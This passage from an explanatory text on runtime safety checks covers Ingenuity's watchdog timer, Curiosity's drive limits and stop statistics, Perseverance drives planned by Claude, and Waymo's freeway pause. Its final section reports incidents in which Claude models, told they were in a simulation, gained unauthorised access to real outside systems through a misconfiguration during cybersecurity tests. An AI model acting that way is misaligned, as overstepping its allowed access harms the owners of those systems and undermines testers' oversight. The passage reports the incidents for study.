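The experiments described so far could compare runs with and without an enforcer. Operators of working machines can rarely do this. For example, they don't send a rover over the same sand a second time with its limits switched off. But their records show how often a tested plan stopped early, and sometimes why.

### A timer that grounded a Mars helicopter

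Ingenuity, a 1.8-kilogram helicopter, travelled to Mars with NASA's rover Perseverance. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had tested it in a vacuum chamber filled with thin carbon dioxide to imitate Martian air. A motorised line pulled it upwards to offset two-thirds of Earth's gravity. According to JPL's *NASA's Mars Helicopter Completes Flight Tests* (2019), the team had by then flown a close copy for more than 75 minutes and the actual helicopter for one minute at a height of 5 centimetres. The team ran most of the chamber tests at room temperature because that was cheap and easy, chief engineer Bob Balaram recalls in NASA's *Flying with Ingenuity* (2022), but repeated a few critical ones in the cold.

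On 9 April 2021, two days before its planned first flight, Ingenuity was supposed to spin its rotors at full speed on the ground. The test ended early because a watchdog timer expired while the flight computer was changing from pre-flight to flight mode. A watchdog timer is a simple enforcer that acts when part of a computer doesn't respond on time. NASA's *Mars Helicopter Flight Delayed to No Earlier than April 14* (2021) reported that the helicopter was safe and the timer had "worked as planned".

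The watchdog ran on a separate chip that monitored the microcontrollers in charge of flight. According to NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021), the chip detected violations of its strict timing requirements during the change to flight mode and blocked the change. Without flight mode, the blades couldn't reach full speed. The refusal was correct under the watchdog's rule, but no one knows whether the helicopter would have flown safely anyway. The watchdog needed no backup controller because a helicopter that hasn't left the ground is already safe.

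The team considered two remedies. One was to change the flight software so that the two flight controllers started up differently. NASA's *Work Progresses Toward Ingenuity's First Flight on Mars* (2021) described this as the most robust option, but it would have required the team to alter software that had been stable for almost two years, validate the new version, send it to Mars and repeat the rotor tests. The other was to add a few commands that slightly changed the timing of the switch to flight mode.

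The team chose the added commands. Project manager MiMi Aung wrote in NASA's *Why We Choose to Try Our First Helicopter Flight on Monday* (2021) that tests on Ingenuity itself indicated the commands would work about 85% of the time. If they failed, the helicopter would stay safely on the ground and the team could try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is about 98%. The commands worked in a full-speed spin test on 16 April and again on 19 April, when Ingenuity made its first flight.

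The flight planned for 29 April didn't take place because the helicopter failed to enter flight mode. NASA (2021) said this was in line with the expected 15% failure rate. At that rate, the chance of completing the first seven flights without such a delay was about 32%. In June, the team installed the new software after all, and the eighth flight went ahead normally. That flight alone is weak evidence that the repair worked, since the old method would also have worked 85% of the time. The better evidence is that the team had identified the cause and changed the software to remove it.

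JPL's chamber reproduced the thin air and weak gravity of Mars, but the fault that grounded the helicopter was in the timing between its chips. NASA didn't explain in its updates on the repair why this fault hadn't stopped the tests on Earth.

The watchdog had blocked flights that might have gone well. The sixth flight passed its preflight checks, but a different timing problem arose in the air. Some images from the navigation camera went missing on their way through the computer, and the helicopter became unstable. The team suspected that taking large colour photographs had overloaded the processor, so it took no colour photographs on the next two flights and prepared an update to detect and correct missing images.

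### How a simulation sets a rover's limits

The rover Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012. Radio signals take 8 to 21 minutes each way, so its drivers on Earth can't intervene during a drive. They plan each drive in advance and simulate it by placing a model of the rover on a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The simulation predicts how far the rover will tilt and how much its suspension will bend. The drivers typically set the tilt limit a little above the highest simulated value, and do the same for the suspension when they expect rough ground. On Mars, software checks the rover's state eight times a second and stops the rover if it exceeds a limit.

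These limits also test the simulation. *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* (Rankin, Maimone and colleagues) explains that an angle outside the expected range indicates a mismatch with the plan. The rover may have drifted off course, or the simulated terrain may not match the real terrain. The ModelPlex monitors described earlier work on a similar principle.

On sol (Martian day) 472, the simulation predicted a maximum tilt of 8 degrees, and the drivers set the limit at 12. The rover reached 12.3 degrees while driving uphill and stopped. The tilt itself was probably harmless, since the rover's usual limit is 30 degrees and it tilted by more than 25 on a later drive. But the prediction was more than 4 degrees too low, and without the tighter limit the rover would have kept driving over ground its drivers had misjudged.

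In its first seven years, Curiosity attempted 738 drives and completed 622 of them, or 84%. Its protection software prevented or stopped the other 116. In 53 cases the reason had nothing to do with the rover's movement. The time set aside for driving had run out, for example, or the robotic arm wasn't stowed. The other 63 cases break down as follows:

| Reason | Drives |
| --- | --- |
| Suspension angle outside its limits | 13 |
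| Too much wheel slip | 11 |
| Tilt, pitch or heading outside its limits | 9 |
| No safe path, or an obstacle too close | 8 |
| A motor stalled or drew too much current for too long | 8 |
| Too many failures to measure position with the cameras | 5 |
| A command took too long | 4 |
| The rover was about to leave its permitted area | 2 |
| An earlier drive had failed | 2 |
| Much driving but little progress | 1 |

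The drivers had predicted 29 of the 116 failures, but only three of those in the table. The other 60 in the table were unexpected and affected about 8% of all attempted drives. The rover still covered 91.7% of the planned distance, partly because many drives had gone some way before they stopped. The failures mainly caused delays, because after most stops the rover couldn't drive again until the drivers had cleared the error. They cleared 81% of the errors within a sol or two, but the longest wait was 12 sols.

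At least two stops resulted from badly matched or badly set limits rather than from dangerous ground. On sol 683, the rover's own navigation program, AutoNav, turned it to avoid an obstacle, and the turn exceeded a limit on the rover's heading. AutoNav has no information about these limits, so this stop is an example of a cause of refusal described earlier, where the planner lacks one of the enforcer's rules. On sol 1689, the drivers had set the heading limits incorrectly. The software applied its limits correctly both times.

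Loosening a limit after a stop didn't always help. Slip is the share of the commanded movement that the rover fails to make, so at 100% its wheels turn without moving it. On sol 2086, a slip of 64.8% stopped the rover on an 18-degree slope. The drivers raised the limit to 90% for the next sol and tried to drive forward again, but the slip reached 98.7% and the rover made no progress. On sol 2089 it backed up a metre and took a different route.

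Something similar had happened earlier in the sand of Hidden Valley. On sol 709, slip rose to 77.5%, still below the drive's limit of 90%, but another check stopped the rover. Engineers had developed that check to catch a rover driving back and forth without getting anywhere, and it happened to be on. When the drivers tried again on the next sol, the rover advanced only 7.78 metres for more than 17 metres of commanded driving before a slip limit ended the attempt. Later pictures showed that its wheels had sunk about 9 centimetres into the sand. A stricter slip limit would have ended both attempts sooner. It might also have stopped other drives that got through, though there is no way to tell from the record how many.

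A completed drive was safe and successful under the limits set for it. If the drivers had based those limits on the simulation, completing the drive also showed that the prediction was accurate to within the margin they had allowed. But the 84% doesn't measure the simulator's accuracy, because some drives stopped due to a broken schedule or an instrument. The drivers could also revise a plan that looked dangerous in simulation before sending it, so the record can't show how many bad drives the simulation prevented.

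### Two drives planned by an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover Perseverance drove routes planned by Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Human drivers normally choose the waypoints, the fixed points that a rover follows. For these drives, Claude chose them using orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. It built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work.

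JPL then ran the drive commands through what NASA calls a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending the commands to Mars. JPL used the simulation to predict the rover's position along the route and look for hazards. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. NASA's map of the second drive shows that the actual route followed the planned one very closely.

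In both cases, the plan approved in simulation also worked in practice, but it wasn't exactly the one Claude had written. JPL's engineers made minor changes, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The drivers adjusted the route at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because ground-level pictures that Claude hadn't received showed the ripples more clearly. Anthropic doesn't say whether the original route would have caused trouble.

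Perseverance also steers itself around obstacles between waypoints, using its AutoNav system. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes software that shows the drivers why the rover chose one path over others on 10 December. The result therefore reflects the work of Claude, the simulation, the human reviewers and AutoNav.

Two successes are also too few to establish a success rate. By the same method used earlier for the robot arm's 30 trials, the 95% interval runs from 34% to 100%. If 84% of such drives reached their goals, as Curiosity's did, two in a row would succeed about 71% of the time. This comparison is rough because the rovers and terrain differ, but two good drives would be unsurprising whether Claude was better or somewhat worse than a human planner.

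### Waymo's freeway pause

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). In a separate incident, a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety because workers and equipment were present.

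Waymo complied and also paused freeway rides in its other markets, but kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets. It continued testing on freeways with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

Unlike the onboard checks on Mars, which stopped plans that might have gone wrong, the DMV stepped in after the cars had carried out the wrong action. Its order blocked every driverless freeway trip in California, including those that would have gone well, whereas an onboard runtime check could have blocked only one manoeuvre at one closure.

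When Waymo announced the pause, it said it was evaluating its cars' performance but gave no cause. The incidents therefore don't show whether the simulator was at fault. The cars might have failed to detect the closure, or detected it and chosen a bad route, and Waymo might or might not have simulated closures like this one. Each possibility would need a different fix. We also can't calculate a failure rate from three cars in one closure without knowing how many closures Waymo's cars had handled correctly.

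The case does show that an earlier fix was insufficient. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, and it said the problem persisted despite the corrective steps that followed. Any tests Waymo ran on those corrections didn't prevent its cars from entering another construction zone. The new restriction stays in place until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

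### When the simulation was real

The opposite mistake is to treat the real world as a simulation. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models also lacked the public versions' safeguards, so the testers were relying on a boundary that nothing enforced. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. TechSpot reports that the first three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs. Many of the other runs may have had no internet connection, so this rate doesn't measure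 how likely a model is to act this way when it has one.
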